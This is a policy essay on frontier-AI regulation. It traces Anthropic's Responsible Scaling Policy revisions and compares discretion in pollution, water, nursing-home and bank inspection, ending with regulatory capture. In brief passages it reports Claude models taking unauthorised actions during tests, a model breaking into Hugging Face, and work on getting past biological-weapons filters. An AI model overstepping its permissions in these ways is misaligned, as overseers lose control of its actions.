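High scores in school mathematics aren't dangerous in themselves, and training computation still identifies most of the companies a regulator would want to watch. The evidence supports Heim and Koessler's modest use of it as a filter. But when the filter misses a model, a person has to notice, which is presumably why European law lets officials designate a model for stricter rules even if it falls below the threshold.

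### From pause conditions to public goals

A rule that names dangerous capabilities directly should last longer because it removes one of the two proxies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first company framework of this kind, and the changes to its wording since 2023 are unusually well documented.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023 (when METR was called ARC Evals), sets out the basic design. A developer says in advance which capabilities it could not handle safely with its current precautions, tests for them regularly, and stops if they appear before it has better precautions in place. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would not deploy it, even internally, without reliable safeguards on its use, and would not develop further models of that kind without strong enough security for its weights.

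The design had an escape clause that allowed a company to continue if other developers were pressing ahead dangerously and it had exhausted every other way of preventing this, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for law.

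Anthropic adopted its first policy the same month. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) later described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy grouped those measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level.

Parts of Anthropic's policy were out of date within about a year. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had replaced some of the tests named in the policy with better ones, and could not give confident estimates of the safety margin that the policy required. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and stopped specifying tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often. It also decided that a model's ability to survive and copy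 itself without human help should no longer trigger the next level of safeguards. These changes were defensible, but each made the policy less demanding or less specific.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders. Previously the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users finding a way around a model's safeguards, rather than from the few employees who could steal the weights. The reasoning may well be right, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before it had to meet it, when it activated ASL-3 for the first time later that month.

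Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the whole structure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest revision, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the most dangerous capabilities, the industry recommendations call for developers to make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Instead of promising to pause, it publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals on which it grades itself, and a Risk Report every three to six months.

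Anthropic did keep two conditional promises to delay, both for models that could automate AI research. It will hold back such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and it will match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that all those with such models can show that the danger is contained. Neither promise applies when several companies are closely matched and one of them is careless, which is when a promise to pause would require the greatest sacrifice. In effect, the old escape clause has become the normal rule. Some of the old clause's accountability remains, because if Anthropic justifies going ahead by pointing to other companies' risks, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors.

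### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original idea for the policy, and he led the rewrite after joining Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He had been arguing for the change for about a year when version 3.0 appeared, and he published his own reasons that day. Anthropic's official explanation was that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Karnofsky agreed but put more weight on flaws in the policy itself.

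Under the old rules, Anthropic's models became much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and Karnofsky doubted that this would have happened without those rules. Researchers prioritized the filters that screen users' requests because the company needed them to reach ASL-3. Others then had to build the filters into products, keep them fast and cheap, answer customers whose harmless requests were blocked, rule on exemptions, and persuade partner companies to run the same filters. These people reported to different managers and had other work to do, but because the goal was published, they all knew it mattered. Karnofsky was still unsure whether the goal had deserved so much effort.

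He first criticized how the company had set its harder goals. Its staff had asked what would make the risk low in principle, not what anyone could achieve. The next levels of security seemed to require protecting model weights from the best-resourced governments, perhaps within two years. He saw no way to do this without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing the company so much that it amounted to a pause. The distant goal left people choosing between long shots and ordinary improvements they hoped would be enough, and it did not create urgency.

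Even an achievable goal could draw effort to the wrong place. The ASL-3 work concentrated on a few prominent measures, especially limits on how much data could leave Anthropic's systems, which make it harder to smuggle out a large file of weights. Karnofsky considered this a reasonable bet but worried that the company had neglected many small, dull repairs that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. He also warned that staff who find a requirement unreasonable may satisfy its letter and forget its purpose. This would be creative compliance in a company that wrote its own rule and apparently believed in it.

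The pressure he described to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities was also a pressure to conclude that safeguards were on schedule. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In the same notice, Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like".

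Karnofsky's most original point is that a company can spend a long time unable to show that a model's risk is either low or high. The 2023 design assumed that a developer would at some moment find that its model was dangerous, and could then stop and show everyone why. But Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, and more than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected that if a company paused in this position, rivals and politicians would dismiss it as alarmist and carry on, because it could not demonstrate a reason for stopping. Its warnings would then be less effective when the evidence did arrive.

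This is an insider's account, though he admits several things unflattering to his employer, including that Anthropic was responsible for the common impression that it had bound itself. His account also suggests that only parts of the policy, such as the named tests, became outdated. The requirement for security against governments was badly chosen from the start, because such security was as far out of reach in 2023 as in 2026, and the approach of more capable models only exposed the mistake. Anthropic says that the situation it most feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones press ahead, "has not yet arisen".

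### What a revisable promise is worth

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in 1977 why a promise can fail even when the person making it is sincere and sensible. One of their examples was a flood plain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that living there is worth $5 million to a group of families, that a flood would destroy $10 million of their property, and that a dam would cost the town $8 million. The town is better off with no houses and no dam, so the mayor announces that she will never build a dam. If the families believe her, they stay away. But once they have built their houses, an $8 million dam would save $10 million of property, so a reasonable mayor would pay for it. The families can foresee this, so they build, and the town pays $8 million for a dam so that they can live in a place that is worth $5 million to them.

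A promise to pause has the same weakness. Suppose a company can spend $100 million this year on security that its next model will probably need, while a pause would cost it $1 billion. Managers who believe the company will pause will spend the money. If they expect the board to amend the policy when the model is ready, they can assign the engineers to a product instead. The board must then choose between a certain loss of $1 billion and a risk that nobody can demonstrate, and it amends the policy without anyone having acted in bad faith. People outside the company also plan around the promise. A researcher may take a job because of it, and a legislator may put off a law.

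On this view, the gap Karnofsky describes between evidence of low risk and evidence of high risk is an argument for commitment. If nobody can prove danger when the board decides, a board that reconsiders each case will always find reasons to continue, and only a rule it cannot change would stop it. The timing of the rewrite also fits this view. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the harder thresholds within two years, and the company gave up the promise before keeping it required any sacrifice.

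Karnofsky answered some of this. He preferred revising the policy openly to revising it at the last minute, because a last-minute change would have taught other companies that they could scrap a safety promise as soon as it became burdensome. He also thought that most of the policy's force had come from the fear of embarrassment. He argued that managers push hard to meet a public goal that the leadership supports, even if missing it won't force the company to halt. He conceded that the threat of a halt was a stronger incentive, and that the new goals might prove weaker.

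One early result is in his favour. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic's archive of former goals, records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. The goal was to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its public bounty programme, and Anthropic had been only moderately confident of reaching it. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, and the goal did not require it to give up anything it wanted to sell.

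Outside reaction was divided. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed the Risk Reports and Roadmap but noted that they still relied largely on the company's own reporting. It warned that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it judged honesty about constraints better than promises a company wouldn't keep. One reader of Karnofsky's explanation had expected Anthropic to weaken its promises, and was more troubled that Karnofsky seemed to disclaim responsibility for the lack of regulation.

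Kydland and Prescott's argument applies less well when nobody knows which promise is best. The mayor knows exactly which one is best in 1977, and her only difficulty is keeping it. Anthropic didn't have that knowledge in 2023, and if it had made its promises irrevocable, it would still be running tests that its own researchers consider inferior. Credibility is more valuable when the promise is better, and a company can be much surer that it should protect its weights from thieves than that it should use a particular test every three months. This suggests making binding promises about the few aims that are unlikely to change and leaving methods open to revision, but a promise to pause doesn't clearly belong to either group.

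### Slowing down without a promise

Anthropic slowed its work several times in 2026 after withdrawing the promise. On 14 August it said a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 1 September it had disclosed a pause in some training after its Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Under a small-scale if-then rule, each team could return to its old job only after meeting set security criteria.

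At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No incident had forced the delay. The company would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

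These decisions count against the strictest reading of Kydland and Prescott, since a company that had kept its freedom used some of it to slow down at its own expense. They also went further than Karnofsky had predicted. In February he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one, and he was technically right, because the policy did not require the delay.

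Nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted its delay in August, and nobody can say what would trigger the next one. Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A rival deciding whether to slow down too would need to know how long Anthropic would wait and what conditions would end the delay.

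In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) seems to accept part of this. He still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he asks for legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He considers six weeks a substantial delay because American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart. If they are that close, his company will rarely have the clear lead that would trigger its first conditional promise to delay.

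Mowshowitz wants officials to judge companies and did not find a company's judgment of itself reassuring. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a reply to Amodei, Mowshowitz (2026) called the standard that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate", though he supported Amodei's view that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

### Keeping a rule up to date

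Regulators have several ways to keep a rule up to date, but people can exploit each of them. The mildest is a scheduled review, such as the yearly one in the 2024 model bill, which requires officials to examine the rule but not to change it. Companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, so they can influence a review by choosing what to share. An agency that wants to avoid trouble can also approve the same number every year.

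An expiry date is harder to ignore, because the rule disappears unless lawmakers renew it. That favours the rule's opponents. American rules that made chemical plants guard dangerous substances against terrorists expired in July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend them, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Supporters of a rule can exploit the deadline too, by attaching unrelated demands to a renewal that lawmakers are afraid to vote down.

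Legislators can also set a rule's aim and let an agency change the details. This is the quickest remedy and suits thresholds like 10^25 operations, but in an industry with so few companies, an agency can aim a general rule at one of them. If only one developer has trained a model with between 2 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 operations, an agency that raises the threshold from the lower figure to the higher one exempts that developer without naming it. Updating a rule for everybody is then largely the same as judging one applicant, even though the two are clearly different on paper.

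Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress set economic policy by rules that take effect only after two years, so that nobody could change a rule to escape a present difficulty. Anthropic, by contrast, allows itself to publish a new version of its policy on the day that version takes effect. It has issued four versions since version 3.0, and still listed the July one as current on 2 December 2026. In April the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, but in July it reduced the number of employees guaranteed a fully unredacted report from all regular staff to at least 200. In two of the four versions, it also rewrote the threshold for automated AI research, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

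A two-year wait would be absurd for a definition that needed correcting twice in five months. A more practical rule would let the company tighten its policy at once but make it wait six months, or get an outside body's consent, before relaxing it. The outside body could then hold up a sensible correction for reasons of its own. Somebody would also have to decide which changes relax the policy. Anthropic explained the July change, for example, as a way to protect sensitive information in a growing company. The change may have made leaks less likely, but it also left fewer people inside the company able to check the full report.

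## What studies of inspectors and regulators show about discretion

An official's judgment improves on a rule only if she knows something the rule leaves out. Some of this knowledge could be added to the rule. A factory's past violations are easy to count, and regulators enforcing the American Clean Air Act already inspect repeat offenders more often and fine them more heavily. It is much harder to write a rule about whether a manager answers awkward questions frankly. An inspector who can tell may return to an evasive manager's plant next month and leave a frank manager's plant alone for a year. In the invented example of project approvals, the official's judgment was worth having only if she was several times as likely to trust an honest firm as one that gamed the rules. Economists and other social scientists have looked for this ability in officials who oversee factories, sewage works,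 nursing homes and banks.

### Choosing which factories to visit

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board enforces pollution limits in an industrial state of western India. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) studied its inspectors using a sample of 960 plants. In the year before the study, the Board had inspected about four in ten of these plants less often than its own schedule required. From August 2009, half of the plants received extra inspections, which roughly doubled the number of visits. The extra visits went to plants at random, while the Board's officials still chose where to make the others. The people who decided on punishments did not know which plants were receiving extra visits.

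The extra inspections did little to reduce pollution. When the researchers measured pollution themselves at the end, 61% of the readings at comparison plants were within the legal limit. Extra inspections raised that share by less than four percentage points, an effect only just distinguishable from chance, and average pollution did not measurably fall. One explanation is that inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than on the visits that officials chose. The Board was also slow to punish. It could order a plant to close or have its water and electricity cut off, but even when the latest reading was more than five times the limit, officials took no further action about 70% of the time.

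When officials chose which plants to inspect, they were far more selective. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model of these choices to the experiment and used it to simulate the Board assigning the same number of visits at random. They estimated that the visits officials chose reduced pollution about three times as much as random visits would have.

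A lottery is easy to beat, though. Suppose 10 plants in 100 are flagrant polluters and an official can make ten visits. Choosing at random, she would find one on average, so she would do three times as well by finding three. A simple rule, such as visiting the plants with the worst previous readings, might find as many.

There is some evidence that the officials knew more than such a rule could use. Duflo and colleagues withheld their final pollution readings from the Board and counted its inspections of 388 comparison plants over the following year. The average plant received 1.4 visits. Plants whose withheld readings were more than five times the limit received about 0.7 more visits than plants within the limit. This difference remained after the researchers allowed for each plant's size, industry and recent penalties, and for the Board's own latest readings. Officials must have been picking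 up signs of pollution that their measurements had missed, perhaps from neighbours' complaints or from what inspectors saw on site. The estimate is imprecise, but it is the strongest evidence in these studies that officials used information a rule could not have specified.

Even so, the Board had poor information, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Their simulations also suggest why officials visited a few plants so often. A regulator who knows little does best by concentrating on the plants that look worst. One who knew more would spread visits more widely, to reach moderately dirty plants that could clean up cheaply. Ten visits to one plant may have been sensible given how little the Board knew.

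With good enough measurement, a regulator may not need an inspector's judgment, but the public may not accept the stricter enforcement that results. In Fresno, California, researchers randomly assigned households either to continue with in-person inspections for violations of water-saving rules or to have smart meters detect violations automatically. Automatic enforcement raised the share of households punished from 0.1% to 14% and reduced violations by 17%. People had apparently tolerated the old system because it punished almost nobody. Automatic enforcement produced about twelve times as many complaints, and the city eventually cancelled it.

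### Fitting the penalty to the polluter

California's nine regional water boards use discretion at a later stage, when they decide how heavily to punish a violation. Each board has seven part-time members appointed by the governor and a staff of mostly engineers, geologists and biologists. Under state policy, the staff calculate a penalty from the severity of the violation, then adjust it for factors such as intent, repeated offences and ability to pay. The minimum penalty for a serious violation is $3,000, but the boards have considerable freedom above that. Between 2009 and 2015, the boards changed the staff's figure in 24% of cases.

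Similar violations therefore led to different penalties, which worried people who wanted the state to control the boards more closely. In *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, Kang and Silveira (2021) examined whether the differences reflected the polluters or the officials. They had records of every known violation from 2000 to 2014 and any resulting fines. They focused on plants that treat household wastewater, which accounted for 73% of the violations.

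A regulator can have good reasons to punish the same violation differently at different plants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preventing a spill would cost one plant $1,000 and another $4,000. A fine of $2,000 would persuade the first plant to prevent it, but the second would rather pay. A fine of $4,500 would persuade both, but some spills happen despite reasonable care, so the first plant would sometimes pay far more than was needed to make it careful. The regulator also spends time and money imposing fines. An official who knows roughly what prevention costs each plant can set a low fine for the first and a high fine for the second.

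Kang and Silveira estimated these costs using a set of reforms in the mid-2000s that made enforcement easier. Average penalties rose and violations became less frequent, and the size of each plant's response indicated its compliance costs. They then simulated penalties if all 221 plants had faced officials with the same attitudes to pollution and punishment. The differences in penalties shrank by only 11%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the disparity apparently came from differences in the plants' costs.

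In another simulation, the boards had to apply a single schedule of penalties to every plant. Average violations fell by 6% and total penalties rose by 1%, but large plants and those that posed a high threat to water quality tended to violate more. Kang and Silveira also found that varying penalties by plant type and location could have achieved the same 6% reduction with total penalties 2.5% lower than under the uniform schedule.

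That last comparison supports detailed rules as much as it supports discretion. The varied penalties came from a formula that used published facts about each plant, so California could have written it down in advance. Kang and Silveira also simulated a fixed charge for each violation. Keeping violations at their existing level then required 10% more in penalties, because the boards had been charging more per violation to plants with many violations. California could also have set those higher charges in a published table.

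Kang and Silveira's model also assumes that officials know how compliance costs are distributed at each plant and use that knowledge well, which is part of what a sceptic would want them to prove. They infer how harmful officials considered a violation from how officials punished it, so they can't tell whether a low fine reflected minor harm or a lack of effort. To test how much this could matter, they simulated a regulator who always attached great importance to clean water and found it easy to punish violations. In the simulation, violations fell by half and penalties rose by 77%. Neglect by officials could therefore account for anything from none of the violations to about half of them.

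The boards also behaved as if violations were more damaging, and cost about 29% less to punish, in counties with high household incomes. Kang and Silveira interpret this as evidence that officials respond to what residents want. Residents of poorer counties might reasonably call it unfair. The Conversation's *Fines for breaking US pollution laws can vary widely among states* describes a review of ten years of Clean Water Act penalties. It criticizes similar differences between states, and adds that persistently lenient penalties can reduce compliance. Kang and Silveira also found that staffing, which has nothing to do with judgment, was a source of differences. In 2006–07 the board for the Colorado River region had one enforcement employee for every 109 permits, and the Los Angeles board had one for every 539.

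### Thirty-one standards and a thousand rules

After watching 59 Australian and 44 American nursing home inspections, the Australian social scientists John and Valerie Braithwaite concluded in *The Politics of Legalism* (1995) that Australia's vague standards produced more consistent results than the detailed American rules. Australia had introduced 31 broad standards in 1987, including one that required a "homelike environment". The United States had more than 500 federal rules in 1986, and with state rules added, most American inspectors were checking over a thousand. People often defend detailed rules on the ground that different officials will apply them in the same way, and the Braithwaites had expected this to be true of nursing homes. They had been rather embarrassed by how vague the Australian standards looked to American regulators.

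In the Australian part of the study, an experienced nurse visited about 50 homes at the same time as the official inspectors and, without consulting them, rated each home on all 31 standards. The nurse's and inspectors' ratings for a homelike environment were identical in 88% of homes, and in 94% after they had compared notes. The correlation between their total scores was 0.93, where 1 would be perfect.

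The American results looked much worse. In Tennessee, two teams inspected the same 21 homes a day apart, and the second team cited only 25% of the rules that the first had cited. In Wisconsin, state and federal teams found 437 deficiencies in 20 homes but agreed on only 8% of them, although about a month passed between their visits. The best American result was 58% agreement on deficiencies, in a study where both teams were in the home at the same time.

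These figures measure different things. Suppose two teams check the same 100 requirements and each finds ten failures, five of which are the same. The Australian study's method would give 90% agreement, because the teams reach the same result on 90 requirements, while the Tennessee study's method would give 50%, because the second team found only half of the first team's failures. The different methods therefore explain some of the gap between the countries. They probably don't explain all of it, because Australian homes failed often and the raters agreed about failures as readily as about passes.

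The Braithwaites' observations of inspectors at work are more convincing than the percentages. Nobody could check a thousand rules in one visit, so American inspectors relied on the few they remembered. "Most are never used," one of them said. Inspectors tended to find problems in their own field, such as nursing for nurses and pharmacy for pharmacists. They often decided that something was wrong and then searched for a rule to cite, and they might find one, three or none. One team rated every dietary rule as met because the dietary problems looked too serious to investigate before its deadline. A dietician who came two weeks later found that a great many of those rules were not met. The long list of rules gave inspectors more discretion, because they could choose which ones to use, and it made their choices harder to see.

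Detailed rules also encouraged creative compliance. Where inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, managers could wheel in sleeping residents to improve the count. An inspector in Chicago found a man and a woman whose adjoining rooms shared a toilet, which the rules forbade. Neither could use the toilet, and moving either would have been upsetting, so he ignored the violation but warned the managers that a colleague might cite it.

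An Australian inspection team could discuss all 31 standards one by one, listing the good and bad evidence for each, and then had to explain its ratings to the home's managers. If the managers or another inspector had better information, the team could change its ratings. Inspectors asked residents whether they liked the food rather than deciding for themselves what good food was, which made it easier for two teams to agree. Industry training also helped. About 93% of Australia's directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards, and when 410 of them rated their own homes, their ratings matched the inspectors' 92% of the time.

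The Braithwaites raised most of the objections to the comparison themselves. They wrote that their hypothesis "may simply not be true", since all the samples were small and every study had flaws. Another objection is that 500 rules give two inspectors many more ways to classify the same problem differently. The Braithwaites replied that this is a real fault in such a system, and that explaining it does not help the home that suffers from it. They suspected that inspectors from different Australian states would have agreed less.

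Inspectors can also agree because they all miss the same problem, so consistent ratings do not guarantee safe homes. American inspectors watched nurses hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors consistently missed such problems on a first visit. In 2019, inspectors found that 45 of the 72 Australian homes run by Bupa failed health and safety standards, and Sheehy (2019), in *Bupa’s nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis*, blamed a failure in the design of regulation. These inspections took place more than two decades after the ones the Braithwaites watched, so they neither confirm nor refute the earlier findings.

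The two countries' requirements differed in number as well as vagueness, and the number may have mattered more. In an earlier Wisconsin project, two-person teams of American professionals rated homes on only 11 criteria and reached a reliability of 0.78. Nobody tested a set of 31 precise rules, which an inspector could also have remembered.

### The same bank under two supervisors

American bank supervision provides a clearer test of whether officials apply the same requirements in the same way. State-chartered banks answer to a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining many of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), based on the bank's capital, loan quality, management, earnings, access to cash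 and exposure to markets.

In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) compared federal and state examiners' ratings of the same banks between 1996 and 2010. The examination schedule was fixed in advance, so federal examiners were no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank was in trouble. If both had judged alike, each would have issued about half of the downgrades. Federal examiners issued 62% of all downgrades, and 69% of those that took a bank to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners issued 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades.

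The two supervisors disagreed most about the quality of a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgment. This rating is also the closest to what the permit official would assess when she asked whether an AI company was willing to carry out its plans. Both supervisors had manuals, trained examiners and full access to the bank, but they still reached systematically different conclusions.

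The disagreement had practical effects. After federal examinations, banks held more capital, reported more bad loans and made lower profits. Some began to adjust their accounts as a federal examination approached. States whose supervisors were especially lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures, and the FDIC recovered less from the failed banks' assets. That pattern alone is weak evidence against the state supervisors, because they were most lenient where unemployment was high, and high unemployment also makes banks fail. But banks with a wide gap between their state and federal ratings were also more likely to get into severe trouble later, which suggests that the harsher examiner had often found a real problem.

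The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012) objected strongly to an early version of the study. It rejected the assumption that "a harsher rating must be correct", and argued that state examiners understood local conditions and could often solve a bank's problems without downgrading it. It also said that state and federal examiners discussed their findings throughout, so the researchers could not treat their examinations as independent. Examiners do consult each other, but this doesn't explain the results. Consultation should make their ratings more alike, so the true difference in their views may have been even larger.

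CSBS made a better argument for judgment when it complained that the researchers did not appreciate "soft information", such as a management team's track record, because it does not fit into an equation. It pointed out that the largest international banks had spent the years before the 2008 crisis putting numbers on all their risks to justify holding less capital. The German banks' biased estimates support that complaint. But if state examiners had been using better soft information, the banks they rated more generously should have done well, and too many of them got into trouble.

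In the abstract of the early version, Agarwal and colleagues attributed some of the leniency to capture. By 2013 they found no support for explaining it by corruption or by state examiners' hopes of getting jobs at banks. They attributed it to concern for the local economy and a shortage of money and skilled staff. An examiner with excellent local knowledge and good intentions may still give too favorable a rating to the only large lender in a struggling town.

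### Contact, feedback and expertise

Officials did best in these studies when they dealt with the same sites repeatedly, soon found out whether they had been right, and understood the work they were judging. The Gujarat board's dealings with one plant show how these conditions reinforce each other. Officials inspected the plant in September 2008 and in January ordered it to close. The plant installed new equipment within weeks, but the board was still not satisfied after two more inspections and ordered it to close again in May. After the plant changed its production process, officials let it reopen in June. In less than ten months, they had learned how the plant's managers responded to pressure and whether their first repair was adequate.

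Bank examiners also returned to the same sites, but they got feedback on their judgments more slowly. CSBS noted that a weak lending policy may do no visible damage until the next examination or later. An examiner can be too generous for years while the economy is growing, with nothing to correct her. Repeated contact without prompt feedback may make an official more confident in a mistaken opinion. Expertise was also uneven, since the supervisors with the fewest resources were among the more lenient.

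Frontier AI has so few companies that one official could follow each of them closely for years, as no inspector in Gujarat could. But she would also have few cases to learn from. Duflo and colleagues analysed nearly 9,000 of the Board's decisions about whether to pursue a plant. An AI official might approve 30 models in several years. If none of them caused a disaster, she could conclude with 95% confidence only that each model's chance of causing one was below about 10%. She would have learned almost nothing about which companies deserved her trust, and the next models might differ from all of those she had approved.

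An official could get faster feedback on smaller questions. The 2024 model bill would have scored developers on how well they forecast their systems' capabilities, and an official can check a forecast within months. She can also see whether a company repairs a reported weakness when it promised to, or whether outsiders get the same results when they repeat its tests. OpenAI admitted that it had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, which gives her some evidence about how reliable its next estimate will be. None of this directly measures whether a company would behave well if a catastrophe were possible and precautions were expensive, just as a bank's record in good years is weak evidence of how it will behave in a crash.

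A government can do more about expertise than about the other conditions, by hiring people who have built and tested such models, although it has to compete with the companies for them. A cheaper improvement might be to have inspectors compare their evidence when they disagree. The Australian inspectors did this before settling on a rating, and the nurse who had worked alone often found that she had missed something.

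How much expertise and feedback an official needs also depends on what she is deciding. The Gujarat officials knew little, but when they chose the wrong plant, they only wasted a visit. An official who regulates AI could still use equally poor information to choose which company's tests to repeat first. If she used it to excuse a company from a safeguard, her decision would be more like the bank examiners' judgment of management, and she might not find out for years that she had been wrong.

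## How discretion is captured or abused

The examiners who rated troubled banks too generously seem to have meant well. Officials can also decide wrongly because they expect to gain from it, or because they fear the consequences of the right decision. Suppose the official in the permit office approves a model whose test results alarmed her. If she did it because she hopes to work for the developer one day, she is serving the industry. If she then refuses an equally safe model from a newcomer, she is protecting established companies from competition. If she refuses a permit because the applicant's chief executive has criticised the President, she is punishing a company for being out of political favour. She might also approve a model she thinks is dangerous out of timidity, without anyone having influenced her, because she expects the developer to sue and doubts that she would win.

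People often call all of these problems capture, but they need different remedies. A ban on taking jobs in industry won't make a timid official more willing to act, and courage makes an official more dangerous if she is using her power against the President's critics.

### Why industries tend to win

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler gave the best-known explanation of why regulation so often suits the companies it regulates. He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil, which he thought cost the country at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans, hardly enough to make it worth anyone's time to find out how the quota worked. The oil industry's gain was worth about $2.5 billion in cash, divided among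 far fewer companies, so each had good reason to spend money on lobbying. A politician who opposed the quota would have made determined enemies in the industry and won little support from the millions of people who had not noticed it.

Stigler also asked why the refiners didn't simply demand the cash. He answered that a subsidy attracts newcomers, who then claim a share. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control who could enter it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

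Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Regulation can also benefit established companies without anyone intending it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports economist Sam Peltzman's observation that large drug companies can far more easily afford to prove a medicine safe and effective than small innovators can. Peltzman also blames the costly American bank reforms of 2010 for the disappearance of many smaller banks. A newcomer may therefore lose to larger rivals even if officials treat them alike.

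Companies can influence an official who has discretion in several ways. Cash bribes are rare in the United States, and jobs are probably more important. A former assistant secretary of defence warned that an officer who controlled a contractor too firmly might damage his chances of a second career. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why a company may prefer offering jobs to paying bribes. When a company hires a lenient regulator, everyone still at the agency can see that it rewards leniency, which they wouldn't learn from a secret bribe.

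Officials also depend on companies for information. A regulator of frontier AI needs the developer's test results, and often the developer's explanation of what they mean. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter describe research by Nolan McCarty showing that decisions on very complex subjects can favour an industry even when the regulator is honestly pursuing the public interest, because only the industry has the specialised knowledge. They also discuss what James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which officials absorb an industry's view of the world until they sincerely believe that helping it helps the public. This can happen without any payment for investigators to find.

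Hiring outsiders avoids some of these influences but worsens the lack of expertise. Under the 2024 model bill, no one who had worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years could have held a senior post at the agency. Mowshowitz worried about officials moving between the agency and the companies, but he also worried that the ban might be too harsh.

### The official who keeps quiet

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1991; details in their 1988 working paper) uses a mathematical model to work out how a legislature should deal with an official who may hide what she learns. In the model, a company knows whether its costs are low, but Congress, which pays for the work, does not. Congress sends an official to find out. Sometimes she finds proof. She can't forge it, but she can hide it and report that she found nothing. A company with low costs wants her to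 hide it, because Congress will then pay the company as though its costs might be high.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that her silence is worth $20 million to the company. The company can't safely hand her cash, and indirect favours are inefficient, so every $1 of benefit to her costs the company $4. It can therefore offer her benefits worth at most $5 million. Congress can match this by paying her a $5 million bonus whenever she produces proof. In general, if her silence is worth *G* to the company and each dollar of benefit costs it *k* dollars to deliver, the bonus has to be at least *G*/*k*.

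Congress can also move from paying a fixed price towards reimbursing whatever the company spends, so that a company gains less by hiding that its costs are low. The gain might fall to $8 million, and the bonus to $2 million. But a company that is reimbursed has little reason to cut costs, so the public pays for some waste to keep the official honest.

Laffont and Tirole measure discretion by how much the final decision depends on the official's report, so making her report less valuable means giving her less discretion. For AI permits, a legislature could require the same safeguards whatever she concluded from the tests. The developer of a dangerous model would then gain nothing from her silence about the results, but the developer of a harmless model would have to pay for safeguards it didn't need.

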